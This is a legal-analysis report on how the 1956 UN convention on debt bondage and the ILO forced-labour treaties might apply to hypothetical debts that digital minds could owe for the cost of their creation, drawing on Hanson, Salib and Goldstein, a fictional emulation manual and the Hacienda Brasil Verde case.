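# Debt bondage in international law and the debts digital minds might owe for their own creation

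## What a creation debt is and why the law of bondage might apply

In debt bondage, a person's labour is pledged as security for a debt, but the work either does not count towards repaying it or has no fixed length or nature. The 1956 Supplementary Slavery Convention, a United Nations treaty, commits the states that join it to abolish the practice. A creation debt is a sum that a digital mind (a mind that runs on a computer) supposedly owes for the cost of creating it.

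Since the 1990s, an economist, a law professor, a philosopher and a science fiction writer have described arrangements in which a digital mind would work and part of its earnings would go to whoever paid to make it. No contract imposes such a creation debt today. Whether one would be debt bondage depends on its terms and on whether a treaty written for human beings can protect a digital mind.

### Digital minds and what they cost to make

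Some digital minds would be emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how engineers might build one. They would take a brain apart, record the state of each small unit and its connections to the others, and run a model of the whole on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding what the software does. Other digital minds would be trained AI systems, if such systems have interests of their own. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that an accurate enough emulation would be conscious and that some AI systems built quite unlike brains could be too. They think it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious. A creation debt matters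 only if the debtor has interests, so the question of such debts rests on the supposition that some digital minds do.

In this report, a "digital worker" is a digital mind that works. The term excludes humans who find jobs through online platforms, although labour lawyers sometimes describe them in similar words. The "creator" is the person or company that pays for the mind and claims the debt. If the mind is a copy, its "template" is the earlier mind it was copied from.

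The cost of creating a digital mind depends heavily on whether it is a copy. A human worker takes two decades to raise and train, whereas Hanson's copies start work at once with all the skills of their template. Each copy still needs hardware, power and eventually replacement hardware. For one more copy of an existing mind, the cost of creation is mostly the price of a computer. For the first of a line, it also includes the brain scan or training run, and a creator who expects to make thousands of copies has to decide how much of that to charge to each. Hanson expected trained emulations to sell their work for well above the cost of one more copy, as software companies do, to recover the cost of training.

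Bostrom and Shulman treat subjective time as proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind running at ten times human speed lives through ten subjective years in one calendar year. A contract for "five years" of its work is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether those are subjective or calendar years.

### Why the question does not arise under present law

A company that pays for an AI system today has no use for a creation debt, because it owns the system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from the position that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them and have neither legal rights nor legal duties. Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Their shorter piece, Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, explains that the company owns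 the system's labour, sells it and keeps the proceeds. If the system refuses to work, the company can switch it off and train a more compliant one. The system owns nothing, and it also owes nothing because property cannot be a debtor.

Salib and Goldstein would change this by giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs. Their law review article argues that this would make humans safer, because an AI system that can trade with people has a continuing reason not to fight them. The Windfall Trust piece argues that it would increase economic growth. It describes the default as an economy of "unfree or bonded labor", and its historical evidence includes research by Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who credit the abolition of Russian serfdom with raising national industrial output by at least 39%.

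With those rights, a mind could leave its creator for another employer on its first day, and the creator would still have to cover the cost of making it. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a June 2025 episode of his AXRP podcast, Filan told Salib that it seemed hard to profit from making AI in such a world. A creation debt is one way to solve this problem.

### Shares, loans and a fictional licence

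Salib answered with two simple versions of his scheme. In one, Congress grants the rights outright once a system reaches some level of capability, and companies either stop making such systems or move abroad. In the other, an AI system gets the rights but owes its creator 15 or 20% "or whatever percent" of its revenue until the investors have received a capped return, such as 100 times their stake. He took the idea of a cap from OpenAI, where he noted that a limit on returns did not seem to have deterred investors. Filan compared the payment to a tax on everything the AI sold that would end once the cap was reached. Salib agreed and added that any such tax would prevent some worthwhile trades while it lasted.

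He also thought the AI might welcome the deal. If it had to choose the rules from behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing its own place under them, it would prefer a world in which it is created and has to repay the cost.

This defence would also justify much harsher terms. If the alternative is never to exist, a mind might accept almost any life that is better than nothing, even one in which it owes a 90% share with no cap. Salib's version is moderate because of its percentage and cap, but neither follows from the veil of ignorance. A designer can also engineer a mind to approve of its own creation, so Bostrom and Shulman would have creators avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable even if it would approve. Salib was, however, thinking aloud in an interview, and he described the underlying paper as one that sets an agenda and leaves many such questions open.

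One sentence of the Windfall Trust piece contains the same idea, that laboratories could still get their reward, possibly through a share of their creations' earnings. Goldstein and Salib give no rate, cap or duration there, and they do not specify whether the share would come from a contract or a statute. I suspect the source matters a good deal, because a share that parliament imposes on every AI system looks more like a tax than a debt.

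Hanson's 1994 version is a plain loan. He imagined an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and is considering whether to let somebody copy her. She asks whether the copy would find its life worth living. If a contract lawyer's wages comfortably exceed the least she could live on, the answer can be yes even when the copy starts out in debt for its new brain and body and must repay the loan from its wages. The lender could be the original emulation or anybody else, and Hanson added in a note that the deal might spread the risk more than a simple loan does, like a joint investment.

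In Hanson's account, if even a few capable emulations reason this way, they keep making copies until wages in their trade fall to the lowest level that any of them will accept. Lenders look for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", because these are the most likely to repay. A copy that runs out of money faces eviction from its brain and body. To discourage deliberate default, lenders might refuse any emulation whose fellow copy had defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies together. Hanson offered most of this as a forecast, though he saw a benefit for ordinary humans. If they held shares in the lending firms, and a large enough part of the emulations' wages went to repay loans, most humans would grow richer even as their own wages fell.

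The fullest set of terms comes from fiction. In 2015 a writer using the name DataPacRat posted *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a mock user manual set in 2040. Its narrator, LoadBear, is the emulation of a man who died in 2028, and he lets anyone download and run a copy of him on certain conditions. The copy will accept an "instantiation-debt" to the person who starts it up, so long as the debt is not unreasonable and the copy has a reasonable chance of paying it off. Otherwise, the person must set the copy free. The terms also forbid torture and require uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the government of Canada and a network of other LoadBears.

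LoadBear has thought about several ways in which such a debt could go wrong:

- Someone who no longer wants a copy should pause and store it, and should at least stop charging interest and demanding payments until it runs again.
- Someone who tries to make other LoadBears pay a copy's debt has, by doing so, freed the copy and taken over the debt.
- Someone who can no longer afford to run a copy should free it, though LoadBear does not expect another emulation to die for the sake of a contract.

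LoadBear gives no figure for a reasonable debt and doesn't say who should decide what is reasonable. He acknowledges that the person running a copy can normally slow it down or delete it, and he counts this as one of the copy's motives for keeping its side of the bargain. Parts of the manual are jokes, and it isn't evidence of how real digital minds would behave. It is useful because DataPacRat worked through cases that the academic proposals don't address.

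### From a loan to bondage

An ordinary mortgage or student loan also obliges people to hand over part of their earnings for years, and few people regard it as slavery. Applying the law of bondage to a creation debt therefore requires some reason beyond the years of repayment.

In a later blog post, *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson disputed the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that all emulations would be slaves and compared several ways of dividing control over a worker. Under full control, the owner directs the worker's actions, usually with threats of pain, and takes all the income. Under what he called the debt package, the worker must pay off a loan but mostly chooses his own job, home and way of life. In a close variant, the worker owes a percentage of income instead. Hanson argued that for complex jobs slavery damages motivation and gains the owner little, and concluded that "Debt should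 be good enough" as an alternative. Yet he also wrote that about 0.3% of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly in forms of debt bondage.

Both can be true, because debts differ in how much freedom they leave the debtor. Hanson's package is mild because of the freedom that goes with it, but a creditor who controls where the debtor lives, what work it does and how that work is valued can take that freedom away without changing the written loan. A digital worker is more exposed to this than most human debtors. Its creditor may own the machine it runs on, may charge it for every hour of its existence, and may be the only party who knows it exists. The worker also could not have agreed to the debt before it existed. A copy comes closest to having agreed, since it will remember its template accepting the terms, but a newly trained AI system has no template and so no such memory.

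None of this shows that a creation debt would break the law. The 1956 treaty was not written with computers in mind, and whether it covers digital minds is legally unsettled. Applying it to them means arguing that its protection ought to extend that far.

### Three specimen contracts

There is no real contract to examine, so the legal tests are applied to the three invented contracts below. All three use the same figures, which are adapted from LoadBear's fictional prices for 2040 and are not forecasts. In each, the mind is assumed to run at human speed, so a subjective year lasts one calendar year.

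| Item | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Creation cost | $20,000 | LoadBear's price for the computer memory that holds one mind; the download is free |
| Power | $2,000 per subjective year | LoadBear's figure |
| Hardware wear | $5,000 a year | LoadBear's depreciation rate of 25%, applied to $20,000 |
| Working time | 4,380 hours a year | Half of all the hours in a year |
| Value of the work | $1.60 an hour, about $7,000 a year | LoadBear's lowest hourly rental price, treated as a wage |
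| Interest | 5% a year | An assumption; LoadBear mentions interest but no rate |

The running cost is $7,000 a year for power and hardware wear. The creation cost covers the first machine, and the charge for wear covers replacing it as it ages.

In the manual, a customer pays $1.60 to rent a LoadBear for an hour of work, which is roughly the running cost divided by the working hours. Treating this as a wage means that the digital worker earns little more than its running costs and has almost nothing left to pay toward the debt. This assumption is harsh but not arbitrary, because Hanson expected competition between copies to produce this kind of wage, and LoadBear himself advises owners to let a copy train so that it can charge more than the minimum that covers power and depreciation. The 84-hour week is also harsh. LoadBear can manage it only with software that cuts his need for sleep; without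 it, his limit is 42 hours.

The cost of creating a mind depends heavily on the date. DataPacRat's working notes extrapolate from the price of computer memory to estimate about $177,000 per mind in 2035 and $2,371 in 2045. A mind made in 2035 could spend its working life competing against later copies of itself that owe a small fraction as much.

Under the open-account contract, the mind does whatever work its creator needs. All its costs go on its account, starting with the $20,000, then power, hardware wear and interest. The contract sets no end date and names no independent person to value the work. This is roughly LoadBear's arrangement without his safeguards.

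The revenue-share contract follows Salib. The mind chooses its own work and customers, pays its own running costs, and gives its creator 15% of its revenue until the payments reach a cap. Salib gives the example of a cap at 100 times the stake, which would be $2 million for a $20,000 mind. The contract charges no interest because the cap takes its place.

The fixed-term contract is the most protective of the three, and nobody quoted above has proposed it in this form. The contract defines the mind's work in advance. An independent assessor sets the wage, and whatever is left of it after the mind's running costs goes towards the debt and its interest. The contract ends when the mind has repaid the debt or after five subjective years, whichever comes first, and any remaining balance lapses.

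To count as debt bondage, a contract must bind a protected person through a pledge of services and must also fail either the crediting test or the definite-service test. The International Labour Organization's ban on forced labour is a separate rule, and a contract could breach it without being debt bondage. The elements to test are these:

- Protected person: whether a digital mind is a person within the meaning of the treaties.
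- Pledge: whether a creation debt amounts to a pledge of the mind's own services as security.
- Crediting test: whether the reasonably assessed value of the work goes towards paying off the debt.
- Definite-service test: whether the contract limits the length of the work and defines its nature.
- Forced labour: whether the creator exacts the work under the menace of any penalty, from a mind that has not offered it voluntarily.

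## How the 1956 Convention defines debt bondage

Article 1(a) of the United Nations' *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* defines debt bondage as "the status or condition arising from a pledge by a debtor" of his own services, or those of someone under his control, as security for a debt. The definition applies if the creditor does not count the fair value of the work towards the debt, or if the length and nature of the work are not fixed. Fifty-one governments sent delegates to the Geneva conference that adopted the treaty in September 1956 (United Nations, 1956), and it came into force on 30 April 1957. Its duties fall on states, so a moneylender who keeps a labourer in bondage does not himself break the treaty, but he does break any law his country has passed to carry it out.

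### Why states added to the 1926 treaty

The Slavery Convention of 1926, a League of Nations treaty already in force by 1956, defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". A labourer working off a loan does not obviously fit that description, because nobody claims to own him and in theory he can leave once he has paid.

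In *Slavery Convention*, an introduction to the treaties for the United Nations, the international lawyer Jean Allain traces the 1956 Convention back to 1924, when debt bondage and similar conditions were first discussed under the name "servitude". In 1949 the UN created an expert committee on slavery. Its members found nothing lacking in the 1926 treaty, but they wanted another that would define the forms of servitude more exactly. In 1953 the UN Secretary-General questioned the need for a new treaty, because he thought the old one already covered most of these practices.

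The drafters left open whether debt bondage counts as slavery under the 1926 treaty. A committee of ten countries reviewed a British draft in New York in January and February 1956. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Draft Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* (1956), the committee's report, records that Britain proposed adding a phrase to the opening of Article 1, following a suggestion from the Anti-Slavery Society. With this addition, states must abolish the listed practices "whether or not they are covered by the definition of slavery" in the 1926 treaty. The committee accepted it unanimously. A bonded labourer therefore does not have to show that anybody owns him, though he still can.

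When the UN Economic and Social Council debated the draft convention, the Egyptian delegate said it was meant to combat practices that still existed, and he named debt bondage first. The final treaty lists debt bondage with serfdom, three kinds of servile marriage, and the handing over of children for exploitation.

### The pledge

The words "status or condition" come from the 1926 definition of slavery. In *Case of the Hacienda Brasil Verde Workers v. Brazil* (2016), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights interpreted them in that definition to cover a person's actual situation as well as his legal one, so slavery can exist without any formal document. The 1956 drafters reused the words for debt bondage, and it would be odd if they meant something narrower there. If so, a labourer can be in debt bondage without a written contract, or with a good one that the creditor ignores.

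The condition must arise from a debtor's pledge of "personal services", meaning labour rather than goods or land. Someone who owes money to a bank and has a terrible job is not in debt bondage if the job has nothing to do with the debt.

The labour need not be the debtor's own. A father can borrow money and send his daughter to work for the lender, which puts her in bondage although she borrowed nothing. This still happens. The *Report of the Special Rapporteur on contemporary forms of slavery* (2016), Urmila Bhoola's worldwide survey of debt bondage for the UN Human Rights Council, describes recruiters in South Asia who pay parents an advance and take a child in return. Some children inherit a debt, and in South Asian farming and brick-making, women and children often enter bondage through the male head of the household.

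Finally, the pledge must serve "as security for a debt". Security is what a lender can claim if the borrower doesn't pay, such as the house in a mortgage. In debt bondage, the security is a person's work. An ordinary borrower may earn the money she owes wherever she likes, but a borrower who has pledged her services has given the lender a claim on her labour.

Bhoola's paraphrase is looser than the treaty. She writes of people whose labour a creditor demands "as repayment of a loan or of money given in advance", and omits the word "security". The difference has little effect in most human cases, since the creditor who advances the money also puts the debtor to work and won't let him go. It could decide a case in which the creditor has a claim on the debtor's earnings but not on his work.

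### Value, length and nature

The first British draft defined debt bondage much more narrowly. It required both that the value of the work did not go towards the debt and that the person pledged "has to serve the creditor until the debt is repaid". During the committee's sessions, the British delegate changed "and" to "or" and replaced the duty to serve until repayment with the present wording on the length and nature of the work. He said he made the changes because the earlier UN committee on slavery had suggested some.

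Four imaginary loans show how much this altered. In each, the borrower has pledged his own labour as security.

| How the borrower works | First British draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The creditor credits the full value of the work; the borrower does named farm work for two years | Not debt bondage | Not debt bondage |
| The creditor credits the full value of the work; the borrower does any work asked of him, with no end date | Not debt bondage | Debt bondage |
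| The creditor credits nothing; the borrower does named farm work for two years and still owes the loan afterwards | Not debt bondage | Debt bondage |
| The creditor credits nothing; the borrower does any work asked of him until he has repaid the loan | Debt bondage | Debt bondage |

The draft covered one of the four loans, and the treaty covers three. Under the treaty, a creditor who counts the work fairly toward the debt is still holding someone in debt bondage if the service has no limit. The same is true of a creditor who asks for a short, well-defined job but credits nothing for it.

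The Convention allows people to repay debts by working. Suppose a farm worker borrows $600 without interest from a landowner and agrees to repay him by harvesting, for which fair pay is $100 a month. If the landowner credits her with $100 each month and lets her go after six months, Article 1(a) does not apply. Other rules might still apply if, for instance, he locks her in at night.

If the landowner decides that her work is worth only $20 a month, the same debt takes her thirty months, and he could still insist that he has credited the value of her work throughout. The Yugoslav delegate proposed the words "as reasonably assessed" to address this problem. According to the committee's report to the UN Economic and Social Council, he felt that a debtor was in a weak position to negotiate with a creditor, so the state had the right and the duty to determine whether the value was reasonable.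 Britain accepted the addition at once. The treaty does not name an assessor, but this history counts against leaving the valuation to the creditor.

The Convention's text is equally authentic in five languages, including English and French. The UK Foreign Office's *Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery* (1957) prints these two side by side. The French has "valeur équitable", or fair value, where the English has value "as reasonably assessed". The French also repeats the word for "if" before each condition, which makes it even clearer that the conditions are alternatives.

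The French text is less helpful on another point. Suppose a contract limits the services to five years but lets the creditor demand any kind of work. The natural reading of the English is that length and nature must both be settled, so this contract would count as debt bondage. The French describes services whose length is not limited, "ni leur caractère défini" (nor their nature defined), which could mean that this part of the definition applies only when both are missing. Bhoola writes "and/or" here, so on her reading either omission is enough.

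Her reading is the better one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the Inter-American Court applied in the Brazilian case, requires an interpreter to give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in light of its object and purpose. The purpose of the 1956 Convention is to end a form of servile labour, and a creditor who can assign any task for five years has a great deal of power over the debtor. On this reading, a contract passes the definite-service test only if it both limits the length of the work and defines its nature. However, the text still leaves creditors room to argue otherwise.

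The abandoned British wording also has some bearing on what counts as a limit, because that first draft treated service "until the debt is repaid" as a mark of bondage. A creditor who cites repayment as the end date is relying on that same term, and he may control how fast the debt is repaid. But the drafters removed those words and didn't record an opinion on whether repayment can ever be a sufficient limit.

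### What the definition leaves out

Article 1(a) contains no reference to consent. In the usual case the debtor did agree, because a pledge is something that a person gives.

The rest of the Convention suggests that the drafters deliberately left consent out of the definition of debt bondage. Article 1(c) covers the giving of a woman in marriage "without the right to refuse", so they knew how to make a definition depend on a person's choice. Their definition of serfdom includes tenants bound "by law, custom or agreement". Article 6 makes it an offence to induce someone to place himself in a servile status, which only makes sense if people can enter such a status willingly. By contrast, the International Labour Organization's definition of forced labour covers only work for which a person has not offered himself voluntarily. A debtor's agreement may therefore matter under that definition,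 and elsewhere in the law, without taking him outside Article 1(a).

The definition also sets no minimum for the size of the debt, the harshness of the work or the length of time, and it does not require violence. Beatings and locked gates appear in many real cases and help to prove them, but a creditor who treats the debtor politely and keeps false accounts can still meet every element.

### Slavery, servitude and debt bondage

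Article 7 of the 1956 Convention keeps the 1926 definition of slavery and creates a separate category, the "person of servile status", for anyone in debt bondage or one of the other banned practices in Article 1. The Inter-American Court therefore overstates the change when it describes the Convention, at one point in its judgment, as having expanded the definition of slavery.

Slavery depends on ownership, and since no country now allows one person to own another in law, courts have had to decide what ownership means without legal title. The Inter-American Court equates it with possession, in the sense of one person's control over another. It looks for these signs:

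- control over the person's autonomy, or restrictions on it
- loss or restriction of freedom of movement
- some gain to the perpetrator
- the absence of free consent, or threats, force or deception that make consent irrelevant
- physical force or psychological oppression
- the victim's vulnerability
- detention or captivity
- exploitation

It took most of the list from *Kunarac*, a war crimes case decided by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

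Servitude is harder to define. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 both ban it, but Allain points out that the Covenant does not define it. The European Court of Human Rights did so in *Siliadin v. France* in 2005, a case about a girl who worked for a household and had no resources of her own and nowhere else to live. Under the court's definition, servitude is an obligation to provide services under coercion, together with an obligation to live on another person's property and the impossibility of changing one's condition. The Inter-American Court has adopted the same definition.

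The British draft of the 1956 Convention had the word "servitude" in its title, but the final version does not. Allain argues that states renamed servitude because the Universal Declaration says no one may be held in it, so they could hardly sign a treaty that allowed them to abolish it gradually. The drafting committee's report to the UN Economic and Social Council gives a different reason. Some members said the word was hard to translate, particularly into Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and the Soviet delegate proposed the present title. He was the main opponent of gradual abolition, so he is unlikely to have changed the name to protect that policy, though other delegates may have had Allain's reason in mind when they agreed.

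Debt bondage, servitude and slavery can overlap because they depend on different facts. Debt bondage depends on what the debtor pledged, how the creditor credits the work against the debt, and when the work ends. Servitude depends on coercion and on whether the person can change his situation. Slavery depends on how completely someone else controls him. A labourer who sleeps at home every night can be in debt bondage without being a slave if his creditor undervalues the work he pledged. A prisoner forced to work at gunpoint may be a slave, but he is not in debt bondage if he owes nothing. Bhoola's report to the UN Human Rights Council treats debt bondage as a type of servitude that can also be slavery when there are signs of ownership.

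Bhoola's report wrongly presents a passage from the ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 (No. 29) as the definition of debt bondage. The passage defines forced labour, and the Convention does not define debt bondage. Bhoola correctly adds that the two practices overlap.

### What states must do

Each state that joins the 1956 Convention must take "all practicable and necessary legislative and other measures" to end debt bondage completely, "progressively and as soon as possible".

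The drafting committee nearly deleted the word "progressively". The Soviet delegate proposed the deletion because he thought the word weakened the treaty. The British delegate replied that these practices were centuries-old traditions in some parts of the world, and that abolishing them at once would cause considerable disorganisation. The Dutch delegate recalled that the League of Nations had used the same phrase for slavery itself in 1926. The Soviet amendment failed on a five-to-five tie, and the committee then voted five to four, with one abstention, to keep the whole phrase "progressively and as soon as possible".

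Article 6 requires states to make it a crime to enslave another person or to induce someone to give himself into slavery. They must also punish "inducing another person to place himself or a person dependent upon him" in a servile status, which includes debt bondage. Attempting these acts, conspiring to commit them and being an accessory to them are also offences. But the provision on servile status is subject to the opening paragraph of Article 1, including its wording about gradual progress. Allain reads the treaty as requiring states to criminalise enslavement immediately, while allowing them to end the lesser practices over time.

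The two offences also differ in the acts they cover. For slavery, Article 6 covers enslaving someone directly as well as inducing him to submit, but for debt bondage it refers only to inducing. A recruiter who talks a poor man into a bonded job has plainly induced him. The offence is less clear if someone comes into existence already in debt, since nobody has persuaded him of anything. A prosecutor could argue that the creditor induced him to accept the debt afterwards, or could rely on a national law that goes further than the treaty requires. This is only an argument about how the words might apply to a digital mind, and it assumes that the Convention protects one at all. Even then, the gap would affect only the criminal offence, because the state's duty under Article 1 to abolish debt bondage doesn't depend on how the debtor got into it.

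Article 9 forbids reservations, so a state can't join the Convention and exempt itself from the ban on debt bondage. If two parties disagree about what the Convention means and can't settle the dispute by negotiation, either can take it to the International Court of Justice, unless they agree on another method.

Later human rights law gives states less leeway than the 1956 Convention, which lets them abolish debt bondage "progressively". The Inter-American Court considers that servitude should attract the same protection and obligations as traditional slavery. A state within its jurisdiction probably can't rely on that word if its officials know about bonded labourers and leave them in bondage. The Court has held Brazil responsible in such a case.

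### Hacienda Brasil Verde

Hacienda Brasil Verde was a cattle ranch in Pará, in northern Brazil. According to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog, most of the workers in the case were of African descent and came from very poor regions. In February 2000, a recruiter known as Meladinho went to Barras, in the state of Piauí, and offered workers 10 reais for each *alqueire* (a rural measure of land) they cleared of dense vegetation. He promised transport, food and lodging, and gave interested workers a wage advance of 30 to 60 reais. At the promised rate, a worker could earn back the advance by clearing three to six *alqueires*.

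The men travelled for about three days by bus, train and truck, and went further into debt for a night in a hotel on the way. When they arrived, they handed over their work permits, and the manager made them sign blank documents.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that from then on, nearly everything the workers consumed added to their debt. Someone recorded all their food in notebooks, and the ranch deducted the cost from their wages. They were not allowed to leave, so if they needed medicine or anything else, the foremen bought it in town and deducted that as well. They were paid only if they met production targets, which were so difficult that they received nothing. They worked twelve hours or more a day, six days a week, under armed guard. Many regularly fell ill from dirty water and from working in the rain, but went to the fields anyway because their pay depended on how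 much land they cleared.

Federal prosecutors had already accused the ranch, after an inspection in 1997, of forbidding indebted workers to leave under threat of death. Their complaint cited exorbitant food prices, a hotel bill that put workers in debt before they started, and blank promissory notes that workers had signed. The owner got his prosecution suspended by agreeing to conditions that included giving six baskets of basic goods to a charity. In 2008 a judge ended the case against the recruiter and the manager because so much time had passed.

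In early March 2000 a guard beat two young workers, Antônio Francisco da Silva and Gonçalo Luiz Furtado, who had said they were too ill to work. They escaped through the forest and reached the federal police in Marabá, where an officer told them to come back in two days because it was carnival. A church organisation, the Comissão Pastoral da Terra, took them in. Labour inspectors and police went to the ranch on 15 March and asked the workers whether they wanted to go home, and all of them did. The next day the inspectors made a manager pay the wages owed and return the work permits.

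The Court found that the workers were in debt bondage. From the time they took the advance until they received their small wages, less deductions, they were running up "a debt that they could never repay". The judges quoted Article 1(a) elsewhere but did not apply it to these facts element by element. The facts do fit the definition. The workers had taken money in return for labour, and the guards kept them working while they owed it, so in practice their services were security for the debt. Work that missed the target earned nothing towards the debt. Inspectors also found that the ranch had made workers sign blank contracts, some for a fixed term and others indefinite, so the workers could not know what they had agreed to do or for how long.

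The Court's phrase describes the ranch well but is a poor substitute for the definition, because the debtor's ability to repay is not an element of Article 1(a). A debt that someone could clear in a year is debt bondage if the creditor undervalues the work or can demand any service for any length of time. A debt far too large to repay can fall outside the definition if the creditor credits the work fairly and the contract releases the debtor on a fixed date. Impossibility of repayment is still strong evidence that something is wrong with the accounts, and a court will naturally notice it first.

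The judges also held that the treatment of the 85 workers went beyond debt bondage and forced labour and amounted to slavery. They relied on the control exercised by the foremen and armed guards, who used threats and violence to restrict the workers' liberty without their free consent and exploit their labour in inhumane conditions. The workers were vulnerable, the ranch was isolated, and they could not change their situation. The Court also found that they were victims of trafficking, because the recruiter had brought them there by fraud, and neither this finding nor the finding of slavery depended on the size of the debt.

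State officials had not run the ranch or taken part in the exploitation, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights still held Brazil responsible for violating the right not to be subjected to slavery and trafficking, according to the official Spanish summary, *Caso Trabajadores de la Hacienda Brasil Verde vs. Brasil* (2016). The Court decided the case under the American Convention on Human Rights and used the 1956 treaty as an aid to interpretation. Its finding of debt bondage is therefore good evidence of how judges understand the term, though it does not bind states outside the Court's jurisdiction.

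### How creditors keep a debt alive today

Article 1(a) of the 1956 Convention does not limit debt bondage to arrangements known in 1956. The Convention requires states to abolish debt bondage where it "still" exists, which might suggest that the drafters had only old customs in mind, but Bhoola considers the definition broad enough to cover both feudal systems of labour and migrants who leave home owing the costs of their own recruitment.

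Most of the methods in her report to the UN Human Rights Council involve bookkeeping. Employers adjust the interest rate, deduct penalties for supposedly poor work, or charge high prices for tools and basic goods, any of which can keep a debt from shrinking however hard the debtor works. Mine workers in North and South Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, borrow to buy food, supplies and tools when they start, then borrow more to meet their basic needs. Elsewhere in the country, some Bantu creditors have reportedly given food to indigenous children and then added it to their parents' debts at an inflated price.

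Tobacco farming in Malawi works in a similar way on a larger scale. The estate owner provides a tenant family with land, food and housing, lends them tools, and deducts the costs from what the crop earns. Bhoola reports that owners manipulate these debts so that the charges exceed the tenants' income from the tobacco. After a season's work, the tenant owes more than at the start. These creditors can keep the debtor bound to them because they both buy his labour and sell him what he needs to live, so they set both his pay and his charges.

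Bondage in South Asia now tends to be shorter than it was. In the traditional form, a labourer worked for a patron with his labour and his life as collateral, and the debt could pass down the generations. Bhoola reports that this has become less common. It has been replaced by what researchers call "neo-bondage", in which an intermediary pays a migrant worker an advance for a season and settles his wages only when the contract ends. A season is a limited time, and making bricks or cutting cane is a defined job, so some of these contracts may well pass the definite-service test. Whether they are debt bondage then depends on how the wages are finally settled against the advance, which the worker sees only after he has done the work.

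## How the ILO's forced labour rules treat debt

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and trade unions all vote on labour standards, bans forced labour in several treaties. These treaties can also protect bonded labourers, but their test differs from the 1956 Convention's. Debt bondage is defined by the terms on which someone works off a debt, while forced labour is work that someone is made to do under threat and did not offer to do.

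### The definition of 1930

Article 2(1) of the ILO's *International Labor Convention (No. 29) Concerning Forced or Compulsory Labour* (1930) defines forced labour as work or service that is "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not volunteered for. Someone who hates her job but can resign whenever she likes is not in forced labour.

The ILO interprets both conditions broadly. Under *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook for companies by the ILO and the International Organisation of Employers, a threat counts even if nobody carries it out, and it may be directed at a worker's family or colleagues. Work is voluntary only if the worker gave free and informed consent to take the job and remains free to leave at any time. The freedom to leave matters for debtors because many start work willingly and discover only later that they can't stop.

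Article 2(2) excludes five kinds of compulsory work:

- military service, if the work is purely military
- the normal civic obligations of citizens in a self-governing country, such as jury duty
- work that follows from a criminal conviction, if a public authority supervises it and does not hire the prisoner out to private individuals or companies
- work in an emergency, such as a war, flood or epidemic
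- minor communal services, if the community has had a say in whether they are needed

All five exceptions concern what people owe to the state or their community, and none allows a private creditor to compel a debtor to work. The exception for convicts does not cover a borrower whom a court orders to repay a loan, because that order is not a conviction. Even a convict must not be made to work for a private lender.

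Much of the original text of the *Forced Labour Convention, 1930 (No. 29)* dealt with colonial practices, including labour for local chiefs and the use of porters. It allowed governments to keep using forced labour for public purposes during a transitional period, for up to sixty days a year per person, but Article 14 forbade them to deduct the cost of tools from these labourers' wages. According to a note in the ILO's online edition, the organisation's governing and supervisory bodies came to regard the transitional articles as no longer applicable.

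States that have ratified the ILO's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 must suppress forced labour "in all its forms within the shortest possible period". Article 25 requires them to make it a crime, with adequate and strictly enforced penalties.

The 1956 Convention's offence of inducement is hard to apply to a digital mind that comes into existence already in debt. Article 25 avoids this difficulty because its crime is exacting forced labour. Under a national law implementing Article 25, a prosecutor would have to show only that the creator forced the mind to work. This assumes that a digital mind counts as "any person", which no court has decided.

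### How a debt compels work

Convention No. 29 does not mention debt. The ILO's *Hard to see, harder to count* (2024), a handbook for researchers who survey forced labour, still says that the Convention covers traditional debt bondage, because it applies to all work in any sector. A bonded labourer's work must also meet the general definition of forced labour, so his debt matters as a means of making him work.

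Sometimes a debt is only the reason an employer threatens a worker. Prosecutors accused the owners of Hacienda Brasil Verde, a Brazilian cattle ranch, of threatening to kill indebted workers if they left. The threat of that penalty would have put the workers in forced labour even if they had owed nothing.

A creditor can also use the debt itself as the penalty. If a foreman adds a week's wages to a labourer's debt for refusing an extra shift, the labourer will be less willing to refuse again, even though nobody has hit him or locked him in. The ILO's *Revised draft guidelines concerning the measurement of forced labour* (2018), prepared for an international conference of labour statisticians, list "debt bondage or manipulation of debt" among the forms of coercion, alongside violence and the withholding of wages.

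Owing money does not by itself make a person's work forced labour. A homeowner may keep a dull job because she has a mortgage, but her bank doesn't care which job she does and is not exacting that work from her. It is harder to tell whether work is being exacted when the lender is also the employer.

### The later treaties

Convention No. 105 of 1957 is mainly about governments. According to the ILO's survey handbook, it forbids them to use forced labour for five purposes:

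- political coercion or education, or punishing people for their political views
- punishing strikers
- enforcing labour discipline
- mobilising workers for economic development
- racial, social, national or religious discrimination

Collecting a private debt is not one of the purposes for which the treaty bans forced labour, so the treaty adds little for most bonded labourers. It could be relevant if a state, rather than a company, made digital minds work off the cost of their creation. A government that did this to raise national output would arguably be mobilising labour for economic development, provided the minds were people under the treaty. A tax on their earnings would be different, because it wouldn't oblige them to work.

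Convention No. 182 of 1999, on the worst forms of child labour, does name debt bondage. It lists "debt bondage and serfdom" among slavery and similar practices, along with the sale of children and forced labour. If a child is sent to a brick kiln to work off her father's loan, the bondage alone makes her work one of the worst forms of child labour, without separate proof that the kiln owner threatened her.

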